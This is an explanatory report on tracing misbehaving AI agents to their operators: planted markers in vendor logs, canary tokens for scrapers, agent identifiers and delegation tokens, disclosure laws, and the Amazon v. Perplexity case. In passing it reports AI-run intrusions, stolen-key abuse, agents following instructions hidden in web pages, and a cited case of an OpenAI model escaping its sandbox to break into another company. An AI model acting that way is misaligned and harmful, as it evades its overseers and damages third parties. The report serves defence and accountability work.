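Live logs could produce even more false matches. An agent that reads thirty pages for one task will see many of the 28 page types, so a vendor would probably have to score each page separately. A large vendor may also have far more than 10,000 sessions active at once. With a million sessions, even the strictest rule in the table would flag about 2,300 innocent ones.

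The authority could reduce the 1,060 false candidates by planting a second set of markers later and looking for accounts that match both sets. If the results of each round were independent, about 112 false candidates would remain after the second round and about 12 after a third. The real reduction would be smaller, because an account whose agents read many kinds of page is likely to match every time.

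A match on meaning is therefore a lead for the vendor's abuse team, as Chocron and colleagues intend, but is too weak on its own to justify suspending an account. A match on an exact code is much stronger evidence that a session contained the marked text, but the session may be the victim's own, as when Hugging Face sent the attacker's commands to Anthropic's models for analysis.

### What the search needs from vendors

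The protocol covers open-weight models that a hosting company runs for its customers, since that company also logs calls by customer account, but not models that operators run on their own machines. With hosting companies included, an authority has to ask more companies, and an operator can choose a host that doesn't take part.

A vendor also has to keep the text of the calls long enough to search it for the marker. Chocron and colleagues assume that it keeps the text for a limited time but do not say how long. A vendor that deletes the text quickly, or has promised a customer not to store it, cannot do the search. This matters most for victims who discover the damage weeks later.

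The study doesn't show that any vendor has adopted the method. Chocron and colleagues tested it on their own data and report no trial in a vendor's logs. They timed their search for exact codes on up to 13,000 documents and found that the time grew in proportion to the number of documents. This suggests that a narrow search would take little compute, but they did not test it at a vendor's scale.

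The vendor runs the search internally, so the authority doesn't see unrelated sessions. The search still processes the text of everyone who was active in the window, and staff may have to read sessions that match by mistake. Under the four-out-of-five rule for web pages, more than a tenth of unrelated sessions could match.

It matters even more who may query vendors, because the protocol finds whoever read a marked text, whether or not they did anything wrong. A government could put a different marker in each copy of a banned pamphlet and ask vendors whose agents had opened it. A vendor that received only the marker and the time could not tell this request from a fraud investigation. Chocron and colleagues want vendors to accept requests only from authenticated organisations with a legitimate reason, to limit and record those requests, and to review matches before acting. These conditions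 are sensible, but a vendor can't apply them properly unless it also receives evidence of the harm.

### Following a page into a chatbot's answers

A marker can sometimes reveal which company uses a page without the vendor's help, because a chatbot may repeat the marker in its answers. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (Seiden, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses this to identify which scrapers supply which chatbots. Cloudflare used a simpler version to test Perplexity.

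Seiden and colleagues set up 20 websites about invented people and companies, with ten blanks on each. The sites filled the blanks differently for each visitor, so one scraper might read that Alice came from New York and another that she came from Los Angeles. They counted visitors as different if their user-agent strings or networks differed, and each site received an average of 592 visitors.

After two months, the researchers asked 22 chatbots about the invented people and companies. An answer that placed Alice in Los Angeles pointed to the scraper that had received that version. To guard against lucky guesses, they ignored any scraper linked to a chatbot by only one detail. They also discarded all matches on numbers and any details they had accidentally given to more than one visitor.

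Eighteen of the 22 chatbots returned planted details. DeepSeek, Hunyuan, GLM and Liquid did not, often because they found no such person or company. The other 18 obtained the details in several ways, and some appear in more than one row:

| Version of the page in the chatbot's answers | Chatbots |
|---|---|
| Served to the chatbot company's own named bot | ChatGPT, Copilot, Duck.ai, ERNIE, Gemini, Granite, Llama, Nova, Perplexity |
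| Served to Brave's search crawler, a publicly known arrangement | Claude, Venice, Vibe |
| Served to Google's search crawler, with no publicly known arrangement | Grok, Kimi, Perplexity, Qwen, Reka, Step-3 |
| Served to a visitor that named an ordinary browser | ERNIE, Grok, Kimi, Qwen, Reka, Solar |

The visitors that used Googlebot's name came from Google's own network, so they were not impostors. Seiden and colleagues infer that the six chatbots in the third row were using Google's search results. The experiment doesn't show how the companies obtained those results, which they may have bought from a third party. A site owner could block every bot the companies admit to using and still not keep its pages out of these chatbots.

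Blocking a scraper also didn't help once it had read a page. Seiden and colleagues later took half the sites offline and used robots.txt to ask all bots to stay away from the others. Twelve of the 18 chatbots still returned planted details from both groups of sites. The study covers 20 small sites and one set of questions, asked from one university in spring 2026, so it may have missed some of a chatbot's suppliers.

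The method identifies who supplied a page to a product, but not which user asked the question. It also requires questioning the product, which a victim can't do with an intruder's private agent. The results still matter for the vendor search, because they show that a search engine can copy a marker from a public page and pass it to many unrelated users' sessions. An authority should therefore give each visitor a different marker, as Seiden and colleagues did, and keep the time window short.

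### What vendors find from their own side

Vendors already look for abuse in their customers' calls without waiting for a report. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse found by its automated checks and its own investigators.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case, an earlier campaign run through Claude Code that the company noticed in mid-September 2025. The attackers posed as employees of security firms doing defensive tests, but their sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection. They targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Over ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, informed the authorities and notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate.

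Anthropic could see one group working on many targets at once, which no single victim could, but it acknowledges that its view was limited to Claude. The company attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group but published no evidence that outsiders could use to check this. Security firms normally publish the network addresses and files that attackers used, so that other organisations can search their own logs for them. *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (Check Point Research, 2026), published by a company that sells security products, notes that independent researchers disputed the disclosure because it included no such details.

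The breach of nine Mexican government agencies came to light through material that Gambit Security, a security company, recovered from the operator's own servers. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, a single operator used Claude Code to break into systems and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse the data taken from them. Check Point Research counts 1,088 prompts in the record, which led to 5,317 commands in 34 sessions. The record is unusually complete for an attack, but the operator is still unknown.

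According to The Star's *Hacker used Anthropic’s Claude to steal Mexican data trove* (2026), Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts involved. Gambit named no group, though its researchers did not think a foreign government was responsible. *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*, a wiki summary, quotes Gambit's later technical report as describing "a single unknown adversary". A planted marker could have helped an agency reach the same accounts sooner, if the agency had noticed the intruder while the agent was still reading its files. The marker might still not have identified the person, because that depends on the details behind the account. The work was also split between two vendors, so neither had the whole record.

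Check Point Research found that all the operations in its digest were discovered through attackers' mistakes or vendors' monitoring, and none through the victims' own defences. The digest can't show how many operations went undiscovered. The company expects attackers who use stolen credentials or host their own models to be the hardest to identify.

A planted marker can also lead to the wrong customer if the agent's operator is using stolen credentials. A customer's software uses an API key, a kind of password, to call a vendor's models, and the vendor charges those calls to the key's owner. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a politically motivated hacker who attacked European parties and media for a month using only stolen keys, and who mixed the calls with those of the keys' owners. Members of the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for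 about three weeks to attack other organisations. In either case, a marker search would have found the attacker's session but traced it to the key owner's account. The search would still have been useful, because the vendor could have cancelled the key and told its owner about the theft.

A company that resells access to a model can also stand between the vendor and the operator. Ynetnews' *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack 7 companies* reports Gambit's finding that the attackers used the programming agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's records would probably have led first to Cursor's account, and an investigator would then have had to ask Cursor which customer made the calls.

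Vendors can sometimes identify the individuals behind an operation. Anthropic traced an espionage operation to Chinese speakers who were probably in Changsha, and identified two of them as undergraduates at a university in Hunan, one of whom was interviewing for a job at a security company. Anthropic doesn't explain how it learned this, but people who use an AI model for their work often tell it a good deal about themselves. Anthropic also warns that the skill shown in an attack no longer reliably indicates who is behind it, since a lone hacker with an AI model can now run a campaign that once required a team of specialists.

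## What identifiers have been proposed for agents, and does any law require them?

A planted marker can lead a model vendor to a customer account, but only after someone has noticed the harm, and the account may belong to a person whose key the operator stole. Policy researchers have proposed doing part of this tracing in advance, by giving each agent an identifier that leads to whoever is responsible for it. As of December 2026, several jurisdictions require some disclosure that a machine is acting, but none of the rules described below requires an agent to name its operator to the site it visits.

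### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Much of the discussion goes back to *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). The paper proposes giving most of the work to the company that runs an AI system for its users, because that company already sees the agent's inputs and outputs. It calls this company the "deployer", a word that other policy papers use for the operator. In the kettle example, the deployer would be the agent service, the model vendor or both.

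| Measure | Who carries it out | Who could see the result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier, such as a watermark in an image or a header in a web request | The company that runs the agent attaches it | The site, a bank or other agents, depending on the design |
| Real-time monitoring, which flags or stops an action as it happens | The company that runs the agent, or the site it visits | That company or site, which may alert the authorities |
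| Activity log, a record of what went in and out | The company that runs the agent and the site each keep their own | Investigators and regulators, within limits |

An identifier alone may show only that an agent took part. Chan and colleagues suggest adding an "agent card" that could describe the underlying system, the goal and permissions of the particular copy, and the people and companies involved, including the user. If several people reported an agent for financial fraud, a regulator could match the identifier on the transactions to a card and ask the company that runs the agent to investigate it or shut it down.

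Monitoring can stop a payment without storing anything, which suits business customers who don't want anyone to keep their text. But the company would then have no records to search if a victim asked about the payment a month later. The paper sets no general retention period. It recommends keeping more detailed logs for riskier work, and limiting both the number of records an investigator can see and the user-identifying information in them. It cites the US derivatives regulator, which collects identifying details from traders above a certain volume.

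### Binding an agent to a person or company

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats identifying an agent and identifying the person behind it as separate tasks. Identity binding links an agent, or something it has done, to a legal entity such as a person or a company. Somebody checks who the entity is and then ties that identity to the agent. The paper compares this to the way number plates and a registry connect cars to their drivers. A bound identity doesn't have to be public. An intermediary could hold it and disclose it only when someone needed it, for instance to sue.

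Online platforms have a strong reason to ask for binding. Chan and colleagues mention someone who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and creating fake accounts to stream it. Binding would have made those accounts much harder to create. Binding small actions such as mouse clicks is less practical, so Chan and colleagues ask whether to bind groups of actions instead. Records may also need to name more than one party, since an employee's manager or company could share responsibility for what the employee's agent does.

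The 2025 paper also proposes certificates, in which an auditor or the agent's company makes claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use or how it handles sensitive information. An earlier scheme, run by TrustARC (formerly TRUSTe), certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A 2009 study by Edelman found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than websites without one. Dishonest sites have more to gain from a certificate than sites people already trust, and certificates for agents could easily attract dishonest operators for the same reason.

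*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving a separate ID to each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one session with one user, much as each aircraft has its own tail number. Separate IDs are useful because two copies of the same product can behave differently if their users want different things or an attacker has hijacked one of them. If an agent malfunctions and spams several discussion forums, each forum can block its login, but the ID would let the company that runs the agent see that all the complaints concern the same agent, even if its owner hasn't noticed anything.

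Arbel and colleagues go further by proposing a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which AI systems would run and identifiable humans would own. Each of its actions would have to carry a digital certificate, and a contract without one would have no legal effect. Anyone who dealt with an A-corp could therefore trace it to its owners. Agents that buy, sell or borrow would have a good reason to identify themselves, but an agent that steals data would not, because it doesn't need a court to recognise what it did.

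### One record, from issue to revocation

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, describe how to build such a record from OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards behind "Log in with" buttons. Their design uses three signed files, called tokens. The first comes from the user's login provider and identifies the user. The second describes the agent. The third, the delegation token, records the user's authorisation for that agent to do a particular task.

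The record below applies this to the kettle. Most of its entries follow an example in *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a related proposal that puts the agent's identity and a reference to its user into a single token. The companies are made up.

| Entry | Value | What the shop learns |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | login.example | Which login provider signed the record |
| Audience | shop.example | The record is for this shop, and other sites should refuse it |
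| Agent provider | agents.example | Which company supplies the agent |
| Agent instance | agent_instance_789 | Which running copy is acting |
| Delegator | user_456 | One of the login provider's customers gave the order |
| Purpose and limits | Buy one kettle for at most £40 | What the customer authorised |
| Issued and expires | 10:00 on 5 December 2026; 10:00 on 6 December | The record is valid for 24 hours |

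To get the record, the woman logs in to login.example and registers her agent, though her agent service could do this automatically. She can state her instruction in ordinary words, have an AI model turn it into fixed rules, and then approve them. South and colleagues want fixed rules because ordinary software can enforce them reliably, while an AI model may misread a sentence or follow instructions hidden in a web page.

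At checkout, the shop verifies the signature and compares the order with the limits. If an agent misread the instruction and ordered forty kettles, the order would fail this check, although the agent's signed web request would have passed.

The shop can read every entry, but only login.example can match "user_456" to an account. How much the provider should reveal is a policy choice. With an ordinary login token, a merchant can ask the provider for more information about the user. Chan and colleagues think it may be appropriate to let only government authorities see who the user is. In that case, the shop could report fraud by "user_456" but would need the police or a court to learn the woman's name.

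The record expires after a day. If the woman changes her mind sooner, she tells login.example, which marks the record as withdrawn. The shop finds out only if it asks the provider before accepting the order. If it checks just the signature and the time, it will accept the withdrawn record until it expires. Asking every time reduces her privacy, because the provider learns where her agent shops. South and colleagues discuss an alternative called verifiable credentials, which a site can check without contacting a central provider and which can reveal some entries while hiding others. They note that revoking these credentials takes more work.

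The user's signature on the delegation token is meant to show that she knowingly gave the agent its powers. Few people keep a signing key, so her phone or her login provider would probably sign for her. The signature would then be only as trustworthy as the login protecting it.

Agents rarely carry anything like this today. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that no widely deployed token format includes a verifiable chain of delegation. OAuth assumes that a person is present to consent and that one application is contacting one service, whereas an agent may act hours later and pass through several services. Companies that use OAuth for agents without changing it tend to either let the agent reuse the user's own token, so the site can't tell the agent from the user, or give the agent a broad permanent key, which contains nothing about who asked for a particular action.

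### Payment cards

Binding has come closest to ordinary use in shopping, because card networks already connect each transaction to a cardholder. Visa and Mastercard run schemes that help shops recognise approved agents by their signed requests, and both schemes can also carry information linked to the customer. In Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, the agent pays with a substitute card number tied to a registered agent and to the cardholder's consent. In Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, an approved agent can send signed information that helps a shop recognise a returning customer.

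A shop with a fraudulent order can start from the payment, because the bank that issued the card knows the cardholder's name and can tell whether an agent made the payment. The arrangement is also safer for the customer than typing a card number into the agent's instructions. South and colleagues warn that a malicious web page might trick the agent into misusing a number given that way.

These schemes cover only purchases by agents that the networks have approved. A thief who enrolled the woman's stolen card with such an agent would appear in the records as her. An agent that tries passwords or posts false reviews never reaches the payment step.

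### Forged and missing identifiers

Chan and colleagues consider three attacks on an ID. Someone could alter it on its way to the site, invent one in another company's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encryption protects the ID in transit, the issuer's signature lets the site detect an invented ID, and a cryptographic link between the ID and each of the agent's outputs makes it harder to reuse a genuine ID on another agent. The site still has to trust the issuer, and the issuer can be careless. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described it.

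A stolen ID could also lead investigators to an innocent user, who may not have the money or expertise to show that the system failed. Chan and colleagues therefore advise against treating an ID as conclusive evidence. It would be sensible to compare the ID with network logs and payment records before accusing anyone.

An operator can also leave the ID out. The papers' proposals depend on services requiring one, as a bank might before a large transfer or a telephone company before connecting a call. An agent asked for an ID can often use the ordinary website instead and behave like a person, so the site has to rely on error-prone fingerprinting. Even so, *IDs for AI Systems* recommends that services keep admitting agents without IDs, perhaps with lower limits, and require IDs, if at all, only for large payments and contact with people.

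Agents that start other agents are even harder to trace. In one of the paper's scenarios, a user's agent creates several more, some on other companies' systems, to make scam phone calls. If each new agent's ID is linked to the ID of the agent that created it, the police can follow the links from a call to the user. This works only if every company in the chain cooperates, and a user can break a link by copying one agent's instructions into a new session by hand. A company also can't recognise a new agent that a user has assembled from two companies' models. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could trace the calls through internet providers anyway, so in this case IDs would mainly save time.

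### Agents that people run themselves

When an operator runs an open-weight model, there is no agent service or model vendor to attach an identifier. *Visibility into AI Agents* suggests relying on cloud companies instead, since they can notice a customer who rents enough hardware to run a very large number of agents and could ask that customer for proof of identifiers and logs. A single agent on one rented machine would not stand out, and an operator with suitable hardware at home doesn't need a cloud company. The measure would also give a few companies a great deal of power. Chan and colleagues warn that because a handful of cloud companies dominate the market, monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society.

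Small developers and honest people who run their own agents face a different danger. If banks and shops accept identifiers only from a few certified companies, everyone else will have to use those companies' agents, whatever their privacy terms or the languages they support. Two of the papers suggest a free, automatic issuer modelled on Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that gives websites the certificates they need for encrypted connections. But an issuer that automatically approves every applicant learns little about who they are, so its identifiers would help an investigator little more than a throwaway domain does. Checking a passport or company registration would fix this, but the cost would matter much more to a lone developer than to Meta.

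Governments could reduce the legal liability of operators that use identifiers, instead of refusing agents that lack them. Chan and colleagues point to American health-privacy law, under which regulators already consider good practice when setting penalties. Lower liability would appeal to operators that expect to be sued, but not to those that expect never to be found. Arbel and colleagues doubt that voluntary adoption will be enough and call for legal mandates.

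### What the law requires in December 2026

| Place | Rule or framework | What it asks for | Whom it identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act, Article 50(1), which has applied since 2 August 2026 | People who deal directly with an AI system must be able to learn that it is one, unless this is obvious | Nobody |
| California | Bot disclosure law of 2018 | Nobody may use a bot to deceive people about its being a bot in order to sell something or influence a vote | Nobody |
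| Utah and Maine | Laws of 2024 and 2025 | Businesses must tell consumers about AI in certain situations | Nobody |
| United States | Concept paper from the standards agency NIST, February 2026; voluntary | Ways for organisations to identify and authorise their agents | The organisation's own agents |
| China | Labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025 | Labels on AI-generated content, both visible and hidden in the file | The service that generated the content |
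| Singapore | Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, January 2026; voluntary | A distinct identity for each agent, tied to someone accountable | A user, department or supervising agent, within the organisation |

The European duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the AI system or sells it under its own name. It protects people, so an employee answering the kettle shop's support chat should be able to learn that an agent is writing. It doesn't help the shop when an agent only loads pages from its server. Even in the chat, the employee may not learn which AI system is writing, as Chan and colleagues pointed out in 2024.

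The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, left Article 50(1) in place. It gave companies with systems already on the market extra time to mark generated images, sound and text as artificial. It also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. This delay affects attribution because the Act's requirement to record a system's activity applies to high-risk systems, and organisations that use them will have to keep the logs for at least six months. An ordinary shopping agent would probably fall outside this category.

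American state laws mostly protect customers from companies' bots, whereas the shop is dealing with bots run by others. California's law is the broadest because it applies to anyone who uses a bot deceptively for the purposes it covers. It could apply to an operator whose agent poses as a satisfied customer to sell kettles. The operator can comply by stating clearly that the account is a bot, without naming itself.

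NIST's project examines how an organisation can identify the agents it runs and control what they may do, using standards such as OAuth. That might have helped OpenAI recognise its own agents sooner in the Hugging Face case. Neither the project nor Singapore's framework gives an outside party that receives an agent's traffic any new right to information.

China comes closest to requiring a name. The hidden label in a generated file must include the name or code of the service that made it and a number for the content. Under separate rules, in force since January 2023, services that generate or alter media must check users' real identities, for example through a phone number, before letting them publish. Someone defamed by a generated image could identify the service from the file, and the service should know who the user is. These rules cover content, not clicks or purchases, and the service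 can't be traced this way if someone removes the label or copies the text out of the file. They also make it easy for the state to find people who publish things it dislikes.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

No specific duty to disclose agents exists, so Amazon has tried to use older laws. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has a built-in agent that can shop on Amazon for a logged-in customer. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute, according to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?*. Amazon alleged that Perplexity had not disclosed when Comet's agent was shopping for a person and was sending sensitive data to its own servers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026).

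Amazon could already see which customer's account was in use, but it wanted to know whether the customer or a machine was using it. The case is therefore about disclosing that an agent is in use, and only indirectly about naming its operator. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted an "alarming expansion" of a law that Congress had aimed at the digital equivalent of breaking and entering.

In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's agent out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit cancelled that order on 4 August. The decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. Comet runs on the customer's machine. Its agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions, and on the evidence before the court those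 servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that the customer accesses Amazon, using the agent as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They reached the same result under the California statute.

The court thus treated the operator of a local agent as the one who acts, but its ruling is narrow. The judges wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as for a tort, and noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

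Those terms bind Amazon's customers, which raises the question of whether Amazon could sue them. Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments on the case in the same post, sees a difficult trade-off. If courts enforce every site's terms strictly, people could become liable without knowing it whenever their agent visits a site whose terms they haven't read. If courts don't enforce them strictly, a site that has clearly refused agents has little legal support. The judges also worried about users, noting that under Amazon's reading of the hacking law, people could face criminal charges for using an agent.

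Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. The complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). If Amazon could show that Perplexity's servers contacted Amazon's, that would undermine the fact on which the August ruling rests.

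Amazon also blocked Meta's Muse from its store on 20 September, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that the agent could not see people's passwords. Amazon could evidently recognise at least some of Muse's visits without a declaration, since Muse's users began to see a notice about an unauthorised AI agent.

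The August ruling may not protect Meta in the same way. Muse is a hosted agent, so Meta's computers, not the customer's, connect to the shop.

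## What can a victim organisation establish today?

Since the law seldom requires an agent to identify its operator, a victim organisation has to start from its own records. These usually show what happened and when, but the operator's name is more often in another company's records. The victim has to work out which company that is, then persuade it to check those records or get a court to order the check.

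### What each piece of evidence is worth

| Evidence | What it establishes | How it can mislead | Who holds the next link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | A machine at that address took part at that time | Proxies, shared addresses, borrowed machines, or a new customer at an old address | The cloud host, proxy seller or internet provider |
| User-agent string | The name the sender chose to give | Anyone can copy a name | The named company, which can check whether the visit was its own |
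| Valid signature | Whoever held a domain's key signed this request | A stolen key or a throwaway domain | The domain's owner, then the registrar that sold the domain |
| Fingerprint | The kind of software, and whether several visits share a set-up | Thousands of operators may use the same software | The company that runs the software, if only one does |
| Login or account | Which account acted | A stolen password, or an agent acting with or without the owner's approval | The victim itself, then the e-mail or phone company behind the sign-up details |
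| Reused credentials | A possible link between two incidents | Many people may have found the same leaked password | The credential's owner, and other victims who saw it in use |
| Payment trail | Which card or bank account paid | A stolen card | The card issuer or payment company |
| Text left by the agent | Its exact wording, and any names or files it mentions | The agent can invent details, and the operator can plant them | The site that hosts the text, and the model vendor that generated it |

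The FBI announcement *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (5 December 2026) lists about 100 network addresses linked to recent AI-driven intrusions. The FBI uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. It asks organisations to investigate an address before blocking it, because a cloud host may since have given it to a harmless customer. An investigator therefore needs the time of each visit as well as the address.

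User-agent strings can change during a single attack. ARTEX, an open-source tool that uses AI models to look for security flaws, has sent strings such as "artex-auth-pentest". According to the FBI, attackers may change the string after their initial reconnaissance, and some add words like "authorized" to make the traffic resemble an approved security test. The earliest log entries can therefore be the most useful, but most sites delete those first.

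Matching evidence adds little when it all comes from one source, as with the address, user-agent string and fingerprint of a single rented browser. A match between a payment record and a cloud host's customer file is much stronger evidence, because the two companies dealt with the operator separately. Hugging Face and OpenAI connected their cases by finding this kind of match between their own records.

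### How far a conclusion can go

An incident report should state how far the evidence reaches. The confidence levels here are rough judgements, not measured rates.

| Conclusion | What usually supports it | Confidence it usually reaches |
|---|---|---|
| The visitor was automated | Speed, volume and timing | Almost certain for bulk traffic, weak for one short visit |
| It was this software | A fingerprint, or a name the tool leaves in requests or files | Moderate, higher if the tool leaves a distinctive mark |
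| It came from this company's service | A valid signature, or an address on the company's published list | High if the check succeeds, otherwise little better than a guess |
| It came from this account | The victim's login records, or a match in the records of a host, agent service or vendor | High, once the company that holds the records has looked |
| This person did it | Identity and payment records, the person's own devices, an admission | Low from the victim's records alone, moderate to high after legal disclosure |

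A victim does not have to establish these in sequence. For example, a shop that receives a paid order has a name and a delivery address on the first day, but may never learn which software placed it.

Recognising the software is weak evidence of who is operating it, because different parties can use the same tool. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, and notes that researchers and authorised testers run some of them. Microsoft tied one campaign that used ARTEX to a Chinese state-aligned group it calls Storm-0940, and CrowdStrike tied another to Vapor Panda, which is also based in China.

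Microsoft and CrowdStrike can connect such intrusions because they see many customers' networks. But a label like Storm-0940 refers to a pattern of activity, so it doesn't give a victim anyone to sue. Skinner notes that the FBI's December announcement named no perpetrators and reported no arrests.

People can easily guess beyond the evidence when an attack looks sophisticated. Bailey (2026) recalls in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* that many experts he spoke with assumed a foreign government was behind the Hugging Face intrusion.

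### One scraper, from the log to the operator

Suppose the kettle shop's website slows down one weekend and customers abandon their baskets. The log contains 2.4 million price requests from 60 addresses over 48 hours, about 14 a second. Lost orders and extra hosting charges cost the shop £3,000. Chocron and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a badly configured price-monitoring agent overwhelms another company's service without anyone intending harm.

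The shop can be almost certain that the traffic was automated, because the requests went through the catalogue in order, day and night. It is harder to tell whether an AI model was choosing the steps. When the shop began refusing one form of request, the visitor switched to another within two seconds. The FBI lists rapid changes to failed requests among the signs of an AI agent, but a programmer can write the same fallback into an ordinary scraper.

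Requests from all 60 addresses had the same fingerprint, which matched a common open-source tool for controlling browsers. One set-up therefore probably sent them all, but anyone can install that tool, so the fingerprint does not identify the operator.

None of the requests was signed, and none of the addresses is on an AI company's list, so the shop cannot attribute the traffic to an agent service. It looks up who owns the addresses and finds that all 60 belong to one cloud host. The shop reports the traffic to the host, which finds that a single customer rented all the machines. The host forwards the complaint to that customer, and the requests stop on Tuesday.

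The shop now knows with high confidence that one account at this host was responsible, but not whose account it is. Many victims would sensibly stop here, because the harm has ended and a court order for the name could easily cost more than £3,000.

If the shop did get the name, it might belong to a company that tracks prices for retailers. That company's records might show that a buyer at a rival shop had asked for live kettle prices, and that the agent had chosen how often to check. The shop would then know who gave the instruction, but it could still face a dispute over whether the rival or the price-tracking company was responsible for the load.

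The man who collects new-customer vouchers through a shared agent service is easier to trace, because each order provides an account and a delivery address as well as any signature from the service. A shared card or address would suggest that thirty accounts belong to one man but would not prove it, since people who live together also share addresses. The agent service could settle the question from its own account records.

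Chocron and colleagues accept that investigators can follow a chain like this in a single case by combining platform records, payments and legal process. They object that each incident needs its own investigation across several companies, and that agents will cause incidents faster than people can investigate them. Their evidence is mostly an analogy with the American standards agency NIST, which is struggling with a backlog of reports about software flaws after submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. The analogy doesn't measure how many agent cases go unsolved. Their argument is more convincing for small losses like the kettle shop's, where following the chain would cost more than the damage.

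### Asking the company that holds the next link

Cloud hosts, internet providers, domain registrars and model vendors commonly have a contact for abuse reports. A useful report gives the exact times in UTC, the addresses, a few complete requests and a short account of the harm. It should also include what the victim wants the recipient to do, such as stop the traffic, preserve the records or pass a message to the customer.

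Abuse desks can often stop a customer, but they rarely tell the victim who the customer is, because they owe the customer confidentiality. Some forward the complaint to the customer. That helps if the operator made an honest mistake, but it warns an attacker, so a victim of an intrusion should ask the desk not to forward the report, and should leave out of it anything that would help the intruder.

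Response times vary, and firm deadlines tend to apply to official requests. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, requires registrars to review well-founded reports of illegal activity within 24 hours when they come from law enforcement or similar authorities. A shop that reports a throwaway domain has no such deadline. Responses can be slow even when everyone involved is willing to help, as OpenAI and Hugging Face found in July.

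A model vendor needs something to search its records for, such as the agent's exact words or a marker that the victim planted. The victim also has to know which vendor to ask. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) explains that ARTEX has no built-in model and calls external ones, including Claude, GPT and several Chinese models. DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common on the attackers' machines that analysts examined. Records of the calls may therefore be held by DeepSeek or by a company elsewhere that hosts its open-weight models. If the attacker runs the model, no vendor has a record.

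Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns of another obstacle, "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). If the attacker bought access from a reseller, the reseller would hold the next piece of information needed to trace them.

### Records that expire

Each company in the chain deletes records on its own schedule. In 2025, for example, OpenAI by default kept the text of API calls for up to 30 days.

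Suppose the kettle shop notices its loss only when the hosting bill arrives, 20 days after the weekend. The host takes seven days to reply that its customer is an agent company. That company takes another five days to find the task and name its model vendor. By then 32 days have passed, and a vendor with a 30-day limit has deleted the text. The shop could have saved time by asking the host, in its first message, to keep its records and pass the same request to its customer, and by asking the customer to do the same with its suppliers.

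In the United States, a private victim can only ask a company to keep relevant records, because a company that is not a party to a dispute generally has no duty to preserve them until it receives a subpoena. Under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, however, a government agency can require a communications provider to keep existing records for 90 days and can renew the request for another 90. This does not recover deleted records or oblige the provider to collect new ones. Congress wrote the Act with e-mail and remote computing in mind, so how far it covers a vendor's log of model calls is debatable.

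For this reason, a victim of a serious attack should report it to the police early, even if it expects no arrest. Under a presidential directive, the FBI leads the American government's investigation of significant cyber incidents. That work includes identifying the attacker's other targets, which one victim could hardly do alone. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports that on 1 December the FBI set out a programme called Countershift, intended partly to streamline the reporting of intrusions. A shop that loses £3,000 is unlikely to get the same attention.

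### When a court has to order it

In the United States, a victim can sue an unnamed defendant, usually as "John Doe", and ask the court for a subpoena to the company that knows the name. In federal court, the victim normally needs permission first, because the parties usually have to confer before either can demand evidence, which is impossible while the defendant is unidentified. Many courts also protect anonymous speakers. Under *Dendrite v. Doe*, a 2001 New Jersey decision, a plaintiff must try to notify the anonymous person and produce evidence for the claim before the court will allow them to be identified.

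The plaintiff may need a separate subpoena for each company in the chain. Federal rules normally allow 90 days to serve the defendant with the lawsuit, though a judge can extend that.

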